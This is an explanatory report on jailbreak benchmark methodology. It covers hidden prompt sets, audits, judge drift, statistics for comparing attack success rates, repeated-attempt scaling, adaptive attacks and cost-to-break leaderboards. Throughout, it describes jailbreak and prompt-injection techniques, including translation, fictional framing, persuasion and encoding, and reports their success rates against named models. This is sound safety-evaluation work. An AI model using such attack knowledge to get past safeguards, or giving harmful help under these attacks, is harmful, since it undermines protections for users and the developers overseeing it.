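Because the details in the last row are withheld, readers can't tell which attacks produced a system's overall gap. If a negative gap came mostly from encoding attacks, they might suspect that the system had failed to understand the prompts. Maple and colleagues give a reasonable explanation for withholding the details. They want to publish such sensitive results only with margins of error, and they cannot yet calculate margins that include the judge's mistakes. They also treat every release as irreversible, since a weakness stays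 public once published. Child-safety experts advised them that each system's results on child sexual exploitation would be useful to organisations working on the problem, and they expect to publish those results in a later version.

Readers can understand the published scoring rules, and disagree with them, without seeing the prompts. The judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either score makes the answer harmful. A model that goes along with a request as if it were routine can therefore fail even if its answer would be of no practical use. This makes the definition of a successful jailbreak broader than in a benchmark that counts only useful help.

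MLCommons used human labels for 859 answers to measure the error rates. Nine people independently labelled the first 40 and agreed closely on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88, but less closely on the two scores behind it (0.54 and 0.63). One person labelled the other 819. The sample also contains no answers to two attacks that MLCommons added later, so the published error rates may not apply to those. Maple and colleagues disclosed all this, so readers know to be cautious about the absolute rates even though they can't inspect the answers.

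Finding some problems still requires access to the prompts. Maple and colleagues propose that authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the full records under controlled conditions. An auditor could read a random sample rather than every prompt. If one prompt in twenty were faulty, a sample of 100 would have less than a 1% chance of containing no faulty prompts. If the auditor found none in the sample, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for the share of faulty prompts in the whole set would be 3.7%. An auditor could also look for seeds that appear in both the practice and official sets, or check whether any tested model helped build the attacks.

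Good records make such an audit more convincing. Goel and colleagues recommend a log of each run with hashes of the prompts and answers. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If MLCommons published the hash of its prompt set before a test, an auditor could later confirm that nobody had changed the prompts after seeing the results. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the prompts, so the auditor could not use it to judge their quality.

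So far, controlled access has included a review of the attack code by one of MLCommons' own member organisations. This review is useful for catching technical mistakes, but it does less to reassure anyone worried about members' influence. An auditor with no stake in the results would be more persuasive, especially if someone other than MLCommons chose the auditor and the findings were public. But each new auditor is another person who has seen the hidden prompts, so it makes sense to show most auditors only a sample.

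## Comparing scores when the prompts change

Even a well-guarded private test eventually needs new prompts, because hidden prompts leak and attackers invent new methods. But scores from before and after the update are hard to compare, because a difference may come from the model, the prompts or the judge.

Suppose a company's model A has an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% on version 1 of a test. The testers then replace the prompts, and the company's next model, B, has an ASR of 20% on version 2. When the testers run A on version 2, its ASR is 25%, so B is more robust than A on the same prompts. Comparing only the original 10% and 20% would make the company's models seem to have become twice as easy to jailbreak, when in fact the test became harder.

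If the testers have also changed the judge, they can separate the three causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Model | Prompts | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Version 1 | Old | 10% |
| A | Version 1 | New | 14% |
| A | Version 2 | New | 25% |
| B | Version 2 | New | 20% |

The new judge adds 4 points, the new prompts add 11, and the new model subtracts 5, which accounts for the rise from 10% to 20%. The testers can produce the second row with little extra work if they kept A's original answers, because they only have to rerun the judge.

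We can only estimate from these figures what B would have scored on version 1. With the new judge, A's rate was 11 points higher on version 2 than on version 1, and subtracting 11 points from B's 20% gives 9%. We could instead use the ratio between A's rates. Its rate on version 1 was 56% of its rate on version 2, and 56% of B's 20% is 11.2%. Both methods assume that the new prompts are harder for B to the same degree as for A, but B's developer may have trained it on the kinds of attack that version 2 added.

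MLCommons is about to make a change of this sort. For version 1.1 of the jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues plan a new source of seeds, more attacks, an improved judge and more human labels to check it against. Any of these changes could move a system's grade, but MLCommons can rerun all eight systems from version 1.0 because their weights are downloadable.

### Rerunning older models

The most direct way to compare old and new models is to run both on the new prompts. AILuminate does something similar by dividing each system's rate of harmful answers by a reference system's rate. If new prompts double both rates, the ratio stays the same.

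This remedy works only if the old model is still available, but companies withdraw hosted models or update them under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), that model's safety report, compares it with the latest versions of earlier models and warns that the earlier models' scores may differ from those published at launch. Testers can store open-weight models indefinitely, but these are often weaker than the newest commercial ones. If nearly every attack on the old prompts succeeds against a stored model, its scores can't show how much harder the new prompts are.

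A change in the testing method can also make a comparison unfair. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a forecast of how often the model would break OpenAI's content rules in ordinary use. OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. OpenAI had made a similar forecast for GPT-5.5 three months earlier, but it had since changed the method so much that it could not fairly check the old forecast against what happened. To compare the two models, it ran both through the new simulation.

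Rerunning old models on the new prompts can also make the new model look more robust than it is by comparison if the testers built those prompts by attacking the old models. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally robust, and each gives harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 candidate prompts, but only 30 prompts work on both. If the testers keep only the 100 that worked on the old model, its ASR is 100% and the new model's is 30%.

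OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from such a test. Attacker models that were told to jailbreak earlier GPT models generated a fixed set of prompts about biological risks, violence and cybersecurity. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says it expected because of how it built the prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. That is good evidence that Astra's training carries over to another attacker's prompts, but it doesn't make the comparison with the older models fair. Building the prompts against a separate set of models, as Zhang and colleagues did with JBDistill, would be fairer.

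### Comparing answers prompt by prompt

When two models answer the same prompts, testers can compare them one prompt at a time. The prompts on which both models fail or both succeed do not help to tell them apart. What matters is b, the number of prompts that jailbreak only the first model, and c, the number that jailbreak only the second. A standard test, due to the statistician Quinn McNemar, uses:

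z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose version 2 has 500 independent prompts, of which 125 jailbreak model A and 100 jailbreak model B. If the testers treat these as two separate samples, z is about 1.9, just short of significance. Now suppose 80 prompts jailbreak both models, so 45 jailbreak only A and 20 jailbreak only B. A paired test then gives z = 25 / √65 = 3.1, which is strong evidence that B is more robust on prompts like these.

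Pairing helps because the two models face equally hard prompts, so luck in the choice of prompts affects both. It cannot correct for a test that favours one model, for example because that model's developer trained it on some of the prompts. It also doesn't remove the randomness in a model's answers, so testers may need to send each prompt several times.

### Shared prompts and partial replacement

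If model A is no longer available, testers can compare model B with it only on prompts that A has already answered. They can prepare for this by including the same secret prompts in every version of the test. Exam boards also repeat some questions from year to year so that they can put scores from different papers on one scale.

A small block of shared prompts gives an imprecise comparison. With 100 prompts and two models whose ASR is around 10%, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 8 percentage points, although pairing the results by prompt usually reduces this somewhat.

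The shared prompts are also the ones most likely to leak, because testers send them to every model. Suppose B's true ASR is 10%, the same as A's, but B's developer has accidentally trained it on the shared block, and B scores 4% on those prompts. Testers who rely on the block would report a false improvement. They may detect the leak if newer models do much better on the shared prompts than on fresh ones, while older models show no such gap. Even without a leak, the block becomes less useful over time as most models learn to resist its attacks.

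Testers can also replace part of the test at a time, which spreads the change in scores over several updates but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model's ASR is 10% on the old prompts and 30% on the new ones, and the testers replace a quarter of the original prompts each year. The model's ASR will be 15% after one year, 20% after two and 30% after four, even though the model hasn't changed. Publishing separate results for old and new prompts would show that the increase came from the prompts.

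Partial replacement also leaves some leaked prompts in the test. If the testers replace a random quarter of the prompts each year instead of the oldest quarter, about 32% of the originals will still be there after four years.

### Keeping the judge fixed

Changes in the judge, called judge drift, can look like changes in the model. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of attack prompts, and the judge flags 90% of those answers and 2% of the safe ones. The measured ASR is then 10.8%. If an update to the judge raises its false alarm rate from 2% to 12%, the measured ASR rises to 19.8%.

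*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-3.5 Turbo as its main judge. It contains 4,053 conversations in Chinese and English, built with seven kinds of jailbreak attack. The judge scores each of the model's replies from 1 to 10. The lowest score becomes the score for the conversation, and anything below 7 counts as a successful attack. On 100 conversations with human labels, the judge's verdicts were right 95.0% of the time.

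This accuracy applies only to the version of the judge that was checked, and OpenAI, which hosts GPT-3.5 Turbo, can change or withdraw it. The cut-off of 7 also makes SafeDialBench sensitive to small changes in the judge. In the main results, the models' average scores in each category lie between 6.6 and 8.4, so a judge that marked half a point lower would probably put many conversations below the cut-off.

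Testers can prevent drift by using an open-weight judge and saving its weights, instructions and cut-off. But a fixed judge can become less accurate when the prompts change, for example if a new attack produces encoded answers that the judge can't decode. The testers then need a better judge, and should also run it on the saved answers from the old test so that readers can see how much the new judge changed the scores. OpenAI recomputed earlier models' scores in this way when it changed how it scored HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions.

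Errors in scoring can also look like a decline in safety. In a test of harmful requests without jailbreaks, the share of safe answers in the hate category fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

### How evaluation choices move the score

The judge and the number of tries can change ASR even when the harmful requests stay the same. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, using 50 requests from AdvBench. They scored the results with a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a larger Qwen3 model that followed the scoring instructions from StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark. The table gives the average ASR over the three models:

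| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Science-fiction setting | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers to translated requests, and 31 of them just translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help anyone do harm.

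The classifier counted far more successes than the Qwen3 judge for translation but far fewer for persuasion, so a tester who switched judges could not correct the old scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

The ranking of the models was more stable than the ranking of the attacks. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna was the easiest to jailbreak and Llama 2 the hardest under all three judges, although Llama 2's ASR ranged from 10% to 45% depending on the judge. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but this suggests that changing the judge may leave the order of the models the same even when it changes their ASRs.

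Nguyen and colleagues also changed how many answers each attack could get from the model. In the main experiment on Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request could get up to 25 answers and succeeded on 64% of requests. The science-fiction attack could get only one and succeeded on 32%. When both were limited to five answers, the rewording attack succeeded on 16% and the science-fiction attack on 66%. The rewording attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not fully explain the reversal.

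In another experiment, they sent each plain request to Llama 2 100 times with no attack. With only one try per request, none had succeeded according to any of the judges. With 100 tries, the phrase search found at least one success for 100% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and the Qwen3 judge for 50%. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%. A refreshed test that allows more tries could therefore make every model look worse.

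The study is small, and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment or claim that the differences are statistically significant. They also did not check the Qwen3 judge against independent labels, and the same model helped run two of the attacks. But a gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is much too large to be chance, and it supports their advice to publish the judge's version and instructions and the number of answers each attack could draw.

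### How many prompts a comparison needs

Small tests can miss large differences between models. Suppose testers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, using a separate set of prompts for each model. The number of independent prompts in each set is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Each set needs about 430 prompts to tell a 5% attack success rate from a 10% one, about 900 to tell 2.5% from 5%, and about 2,300 to tell 1% from 2%. A test that was large enough when attacks often succeeded may therefore become too small as models improve, even if none of its prompts have leaked. Running both models on the same prompts usually reduces the number needed.

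If no attack succeeds in n independent attempts, the upper 95% limit on the true ASR is roughly 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the true rate at which there is still a 5% chance of seeing no successes. No successes on 100 prompts is compatible with a true ASR of 3%, and testers need 300 prompts to lower the limit to 1%. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit, 3.7% for 100 prompts, because it is two-sided.

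A perfect score also does not prove that one model is better than another. If none of 100 attacks succeed on one model and five of 100 succeed on another, the difference is not quite significant. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.06.

In its forecast, OpenAI used the same test to compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5, but with a looser 10% significance level and no correction for the number of categories. It found two significant changes, including a rise in forbidden sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. With ten categories, chance alone would produce about one significant change.

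*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends more robust probabilistic metrics for safety tests in general. For a refreshed jailbreak test, the most useful figure would be the difference between two models' scores on the same version, reported with an uncertainty interval.

All these numbers assume independent prompts, and variants of one seed are not independent, so they count for less than the same number of separate seeds. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of prompts as:

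effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of variants per seed, and ρ measures how similar the results are for variants of the same seed. At ρ = 0 every variant counts in full, and at ρ = 1 all the variants of a seed together count as one prompt. With 500 prompts and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the results are:

| Seeds | Variants per seed | Effective number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 |
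| 100 | 5 | 227 |
| 50 | 10 | 135 |
| 10 | 50 | 32 |

With 50 seeds, the effective number of prompts cannot exceed 50/0.3, or about 167, however many variants the testers generate. If they refresh the test only by adding new disguises to those seeds, they could not reliably distinguish 5% from 10% with separate sets of prompts. Testers can still use the variants to learn which disguises work on those particular requests.

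### What static benchmarks still do well

A static benchmark avoids most of these problems by keeping the prompts the same. If one research group reports that a defence cuts ASR in half, another can check by repeating the experiment with the same requests. Researchers can also compare two attacks, or test a defence with and without one of its components, and not have to wonder whether different prompts caused the difference in scores. Leakage matters less in such experiments when every method runs on the same model, because the model's prior exposure to the test is the same for all of them.

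In the documentation for JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues recommend the dataset for testing attacks and defences, but say it is unsuitable for judging robustness by existing attacks alone, especially the stored attack prompts.

Static prompts are also the right choice for checking whether an old weakness has returned. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing.

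Results on a static benchmark can be hard to replicate because the software around it also changes. Chu and colleagues spent over 220 hours trying to run the code for 31 safety benchmarks published up to November 2024, and only 39% ran without modification. Some of the code had stopped working when OpenAI released a new version of its programming library. Users who repair such code differently may get different results from the same prompts.

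Releasing a benchmark publicly also creates a safety risk. Chu and colleagues describe the successful jailbreak answers in some repositories as "unguarded attack resources." Ethical considerations were discussed in the repositories of only 6% of the benchmarks, or about two of the 31. Retiring a benchmark does not remove this risk, because the files stay online and the attacks may still work on older models.

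Most of the scientific benefit does not depend on publishing the harmful answers. Researchers who compare defences need only the requests, the attack code and the judge. Those who study judges do need the answers, but they could apply for access. A benchmark builder could therefore keep a public set for research and a separate, regularly updated set for claims about new models.

### When to refresh

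Builders can refresh a benchmark on a schedule. Cao and colleagues promised to expand SafeDialBench every year with new attack methods, accept contributions from other researchers, and track versions so that people could reproduce older results. A fixed schedule is predictable and prevents builders from timing a refresh to help or hurt a particular model. It also suits gradual change like that which Piet and colleagues found in jailbreaks from 2023.

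But a year can be too long to wait between refreshes. One of OpenAI's tests measured resistance to instructions hidden in data from connected services. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of the attacks, GPT-5.2 97.1%, GPT-5.4 99.8% and GPT-5.5 100%. The last three came out within about five months, so a test refreshed annually could have been uninformative for much of the year.

Saturation is a more direct signal, and OpenAI has repeatedly changed its tests because of it. In August 2025, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that its standard test of forbidden requests was no longer informative, and introduced a harder one. In December, for GPT-5.2, it removed from its version of StrongREJECT the prompts that none of its models had failed. Before launching GPT-5.4, it replaced that test with conversations in which an attacker responds to the model's answers.

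Removing prompts that every model passes lowers the scores without making the test better at telling those models apart. Suppose a model answers safely on 980 of 1,000 prompts, and the testers remove 800 that no model failed. Its score falls from 98% to 90%. The models still differ on the same prompts, so a paired comparison has the same power. The shorter test takes less compute to run, but it can't detect a future model's failures on the removed prompts.

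Replacing StrongREJECT with conversations disrupted score comparisons more, because OpenAI also changed what it measured. In the new test, a model succeeds only if it avoids giving harmful help in all of a set number of attacks. If a model has a 99% chance of resisting each attack, and the attacks are independent, it has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. The same model could therefore score 99% on the old scale and 37% on the new one.

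In the GPT-5.6 system card, published three months after the one for GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it was still changing the structure of the replacement test and called the results "directional rather than definitive." For GPT-6 Astra, it published results from both the conversations and its new fixed set of jailbreak prompts, with 95% confidence intervals for the fixed set. Using both is sensible because the fixed set is easier to repeat and the conversations are harder to saturate.

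If builders refresh a test with harder prompts whenever models do well on it, the published failure rates could stay similar for years while the models become much safer. OpenAI built its harder test of forbidden requests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Running each new model on the last saturated test as well would show whether the earlier progress has held.

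Known leakage is a good reason to refresh a benchmark immediately, but its builders have to detect the leakage first. FORTRESS, the data company Scale AI's test of national security and public safety risks, has over 1,010 attack prompts, 500 of which are public. Its leaderboard also uses private prompts to guard against contamination. If newer models began to do much better on the public prompts than on the private ones, while older models did not, Scale AI would have a reason to replace the public ones.

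FORTRESS is also one of four public tests in the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which launched on December 1, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the company, which compares AI models, combined them with its own test, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. The index rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and gives more weight to the refusals. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

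Combining old and new tests makes the index broader but can hide leakage. Suppose the five tests counted equally, and exposure to the four public ones raised a model's score on each by 10 points. The index would rise by 8 points even if the model did no better on the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial. Readers comparing models should also look at the separate scores.

Artificial Analysis plans to add more harms and more sophisticated attacks in future versions, which will make the overall index harder to compare over time. It keeps the launch results in the original article and current results on a separate leaderboard, so readers can at least tell the two apart. The systems can also change between updates. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, so a company could improve its score by adding a filter without changing the model. It runs open-weight models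 without safety classifiers.

A new attack family may justify refreshing a test before scores have saturated. Adding an attack to a test like JBDistill, from Zhang and colleagues, takes little work, but it changes the average. If 11 attacks succeed 18% of the time on average and the builder adds a twelfth that succeeds 90% of the time, the average ASR rises to 24% even though the model has not changed. Builders can avoid this confusion by reporting the new family's result separately from the average for the original 11 attacks.

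## Attackers who adjust to the defence

Refreshing a test keeps its prompts new, but the test is still static, because the testers choose the prompts before they see how the system responds. A real attacker can read a refusal, change the prompt and try again, and adaptive testing lets testers do the same. Even with a secret list, a static test measures only average resistance to one kind of prompt, so it doesn't show how well the system would resist the best attack a persistent person could find.

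### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). That chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299.

Real attempts are not independent, and the true figure can be lower or higher. It is lower if some requests are much harder to get answered than others. These three systems all have an ASR of 1% on a single try:

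| Chance of success per attempt | Requests answered at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 63% |
| 2% for half of the requests, zero for the rest | 43% |
| 10% for one request in ten, zero for the rest | 10% |

For a given average chance of success, the figure is highest when every request has the same chance, so differences in difficulty can only lower it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench requests. Each request followed the simple formula, but the average rose more slowly because a few very hard requests took many attempts.

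Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 followed a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports a rise from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th in one setting without extra safeguards, where the same calculation would predict near certainty.

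These differences can also reverse a ranking. Suppose system A has a 1% chance of failing on each try at any request, while system B has a 20% chance on each try at one request in ten and none on the rest. B's ASR is twice as high on one try (2% against 1%), but after 100 tries A has answered 63% of the requests and B only 10%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, where the attack that did worse on a single try was ahead by the fifteenth.

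Testers can't always afford a thousand tries per request, so Feng and colleagues propose a way to predict the result from a smaller number:

unbroken share after N tries = unbroken share after n tries × (n/N)^α

The exponent α depends on how the chance of an answer varies between requests, and testers estimate it from the first n tries. If 40% of requests have been answered after 100 tries and α is 0.3, the formula predicts 70% after 1,000. In the researchers' experiments, predictions from 100 tries to 1,000 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average.

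Such predictions depend on requests the model has not yet answered, which testers know least about. A request with a 0.1% chance of success per try will usually show no success in 100 tries, just like a request that never succeeds. Over 1,000 tries, however, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also disputes that success rates follow such a clean curve.

If an attacker learns from earlier attempts and raises the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 2% after 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 78% instead of 63%. Defenders can reduce this chance by suspending accounts that send many suspicious prompts. A benchmark may not measure that protection. MLCommons, for example, has agreements that stop providers from blocking its test.

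Some published comparisons of attacks don't account for the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack counted as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the older one was judged on one answer.

### The case for adaptive testing

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The originally reported ASRs were near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The paper concludes that a claim of robustness is convincing only if strong attackers who know the defence have tested it.

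Nasr and colleagues distinguish security from most other uses of machine learning. A translation program that has overfitted to its test may still translate many new sentences well, but an attacker looks for whatever the defence has missed and can choose from an unlimited range of prompts. The researchers therefore expect real attacks to be out of distribution, and argue that a good score on a small static test gives a false sense of security.

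Adaptive tests can miss weaknesses too. On a subset of the cases, the team's automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a human competition collectively succeeded every time.

Results from adaptive attacks are also hard to compare across defences. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and mostly used the test from that defence's original paper, so they warn against using their figures to rank the defences. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not what resources that would take.

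### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, measures that cost. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain. The July 2026 test worked like this:

1. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in over 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.
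2. They prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.
3. They tried every combination on eight requests per domain, and kept it for a domain only if it succeeded on at least four.
4. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests in the domain and again required success on half.
5. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and counted those that reached 75%.

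The results divided the four systems into two groups:

| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

A combination chosen by the expert was about 12 times as likely as a random one to work on Grok, and about 26 times as likely to work on Gemini. However, the expert found nothing that worked reliably on the other two models or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The July results don't cover later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, but FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as companies release new ones.

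Timm and colleagues still used only static attacks, leaving out methods that revise a prompt in response to a particular system. They searched a fixed pool of attacks for whatever worked on each system, which is closer to what a real attacker does than averaging over the pool. But an attacker who also adapts the prompts could find a jailbreak with less effort, or find one where this search found none.

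### How to read the dollar figures

The $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, and many of those found may be near-copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding the first one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

This estimate includes a correction for near-copies. It ranges from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks for Grok, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, uses the simpler average and puts Grok's cost for cyberattacks at $24. It also says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, which can't be right if none worked reliably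 in biology.

The cost estimates depend on how the attacker works. An attacker who skips the quick check on eight requests would pay a median of $925 instead of $164 for Grok, and about $3,300 instead of $393 for Gemini. The systems ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

A high cost to break can also reflect a high price per attempt. If two systems are equally easy to jailbreak but attempts on one are five times as expensive, that system costs five times as much to break. The number of working combinations in 1,000 compares the safeguards more fairly.

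The figure for the two strongest systems is especially rough. The detailed results give the same lower limit, $14,200, wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, but the published formula should give different limits for systems with different prices. The limit therefore looks like a single cap applied to every system, and it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

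The judge may have missed some universal jailbreaks. In a check against human labels, it marked 2.3% of unsuccessful attempts as successful but missed 23.6% of successful ones. At those rates, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% and fail the test. The judge probably does better on the strongest attacks, since hundreds of combinations passed in other domains. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

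### Fixed prompts and cost to break compared

| | Unseen fixed prompts | Cost to break |
|---|---|---|
| Expense | About 3,000 attack prompts per system in the MLCommons jailbreak test | 60,000 attempts per system in FAR.AI's first stage alone |
| Repeatability | Anyone with the list can rerun it, until it leaks | A new random sample gives a different count, and another expert would choose other combinations |
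| Fairness between systems | All face the same prompts, but some may have trained on similar ones | All face the same combinations, but the cost also depends on the system's price |
| Claim it supports | How often prompts like these succeed | What a particular kind of attacker would spend to find a reliable attack |

Fully adaptive testing usually takes even more resources. Timm and colleagues left it out partly because they had the resources to run it on only a handful of prompts, not on the full set of requests and combinations. It is also harder to make fair, because testers may put more skill or effort into attacking one system than another. However, a successful adaptive attack does prove that the system can be broken.

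These differences help explain why public reports about jailbreaks seem to conflict. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, a safeguards tester says that jailbreaking looks very easy on social media and perhaps very hard in company papers. Both impressions can be accurate if the social media posts show people's best attempts and the papers give an average.

### Why fixed prompts are still useful

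A fixed test can reveal a weak defence before anyone runs an adaptive test. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. DeepSeek could have found the problem by running that one prompt before release.

Random attacks, which take little effort, may also find the same weak points as experts do. They understated how vulnerable Grok and Gemini were, but ranking the ten combinations of domain and system by average success rate gave nearly the same order for random and expert attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93). This comparison covers only two systems, and both sets of attacks used the same 67 techniques, so a new kind of attack might reveal different weaknesses.

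Low cost also lets testers cover more models. Gray Swan's private chemical and biological tests cover 54 models, whereas FAR.AI's July report covers seven, including earlier versions. A buyer choosing between dozens of models needs results from the same test for all of them, and a developer needs a test cheap enough to run on every new version.

A good test result does not prove that a model is robust. In the MLCommons test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave fewer harmful answers when attacked than when not attacked, but FAR.AI broke its safeguards almost every time. The two tests used different harmful requests, which may explain part of the contrast, but MLCommons' fixed set of attacks clearly missed a serious weakness.

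Nasr and colleagues are therefore right that a low ASR on fixed prompts can't establish that a defence will withstand a determined attacker. But a high ASR on the same prompts is good evidence of a problem if the judge is accurate, and testing with fixed prompts takes much less work than adaptive testing. Developers can run unseen fixed prompts first, fix what fails, and save adaptive testing for systems that pass.
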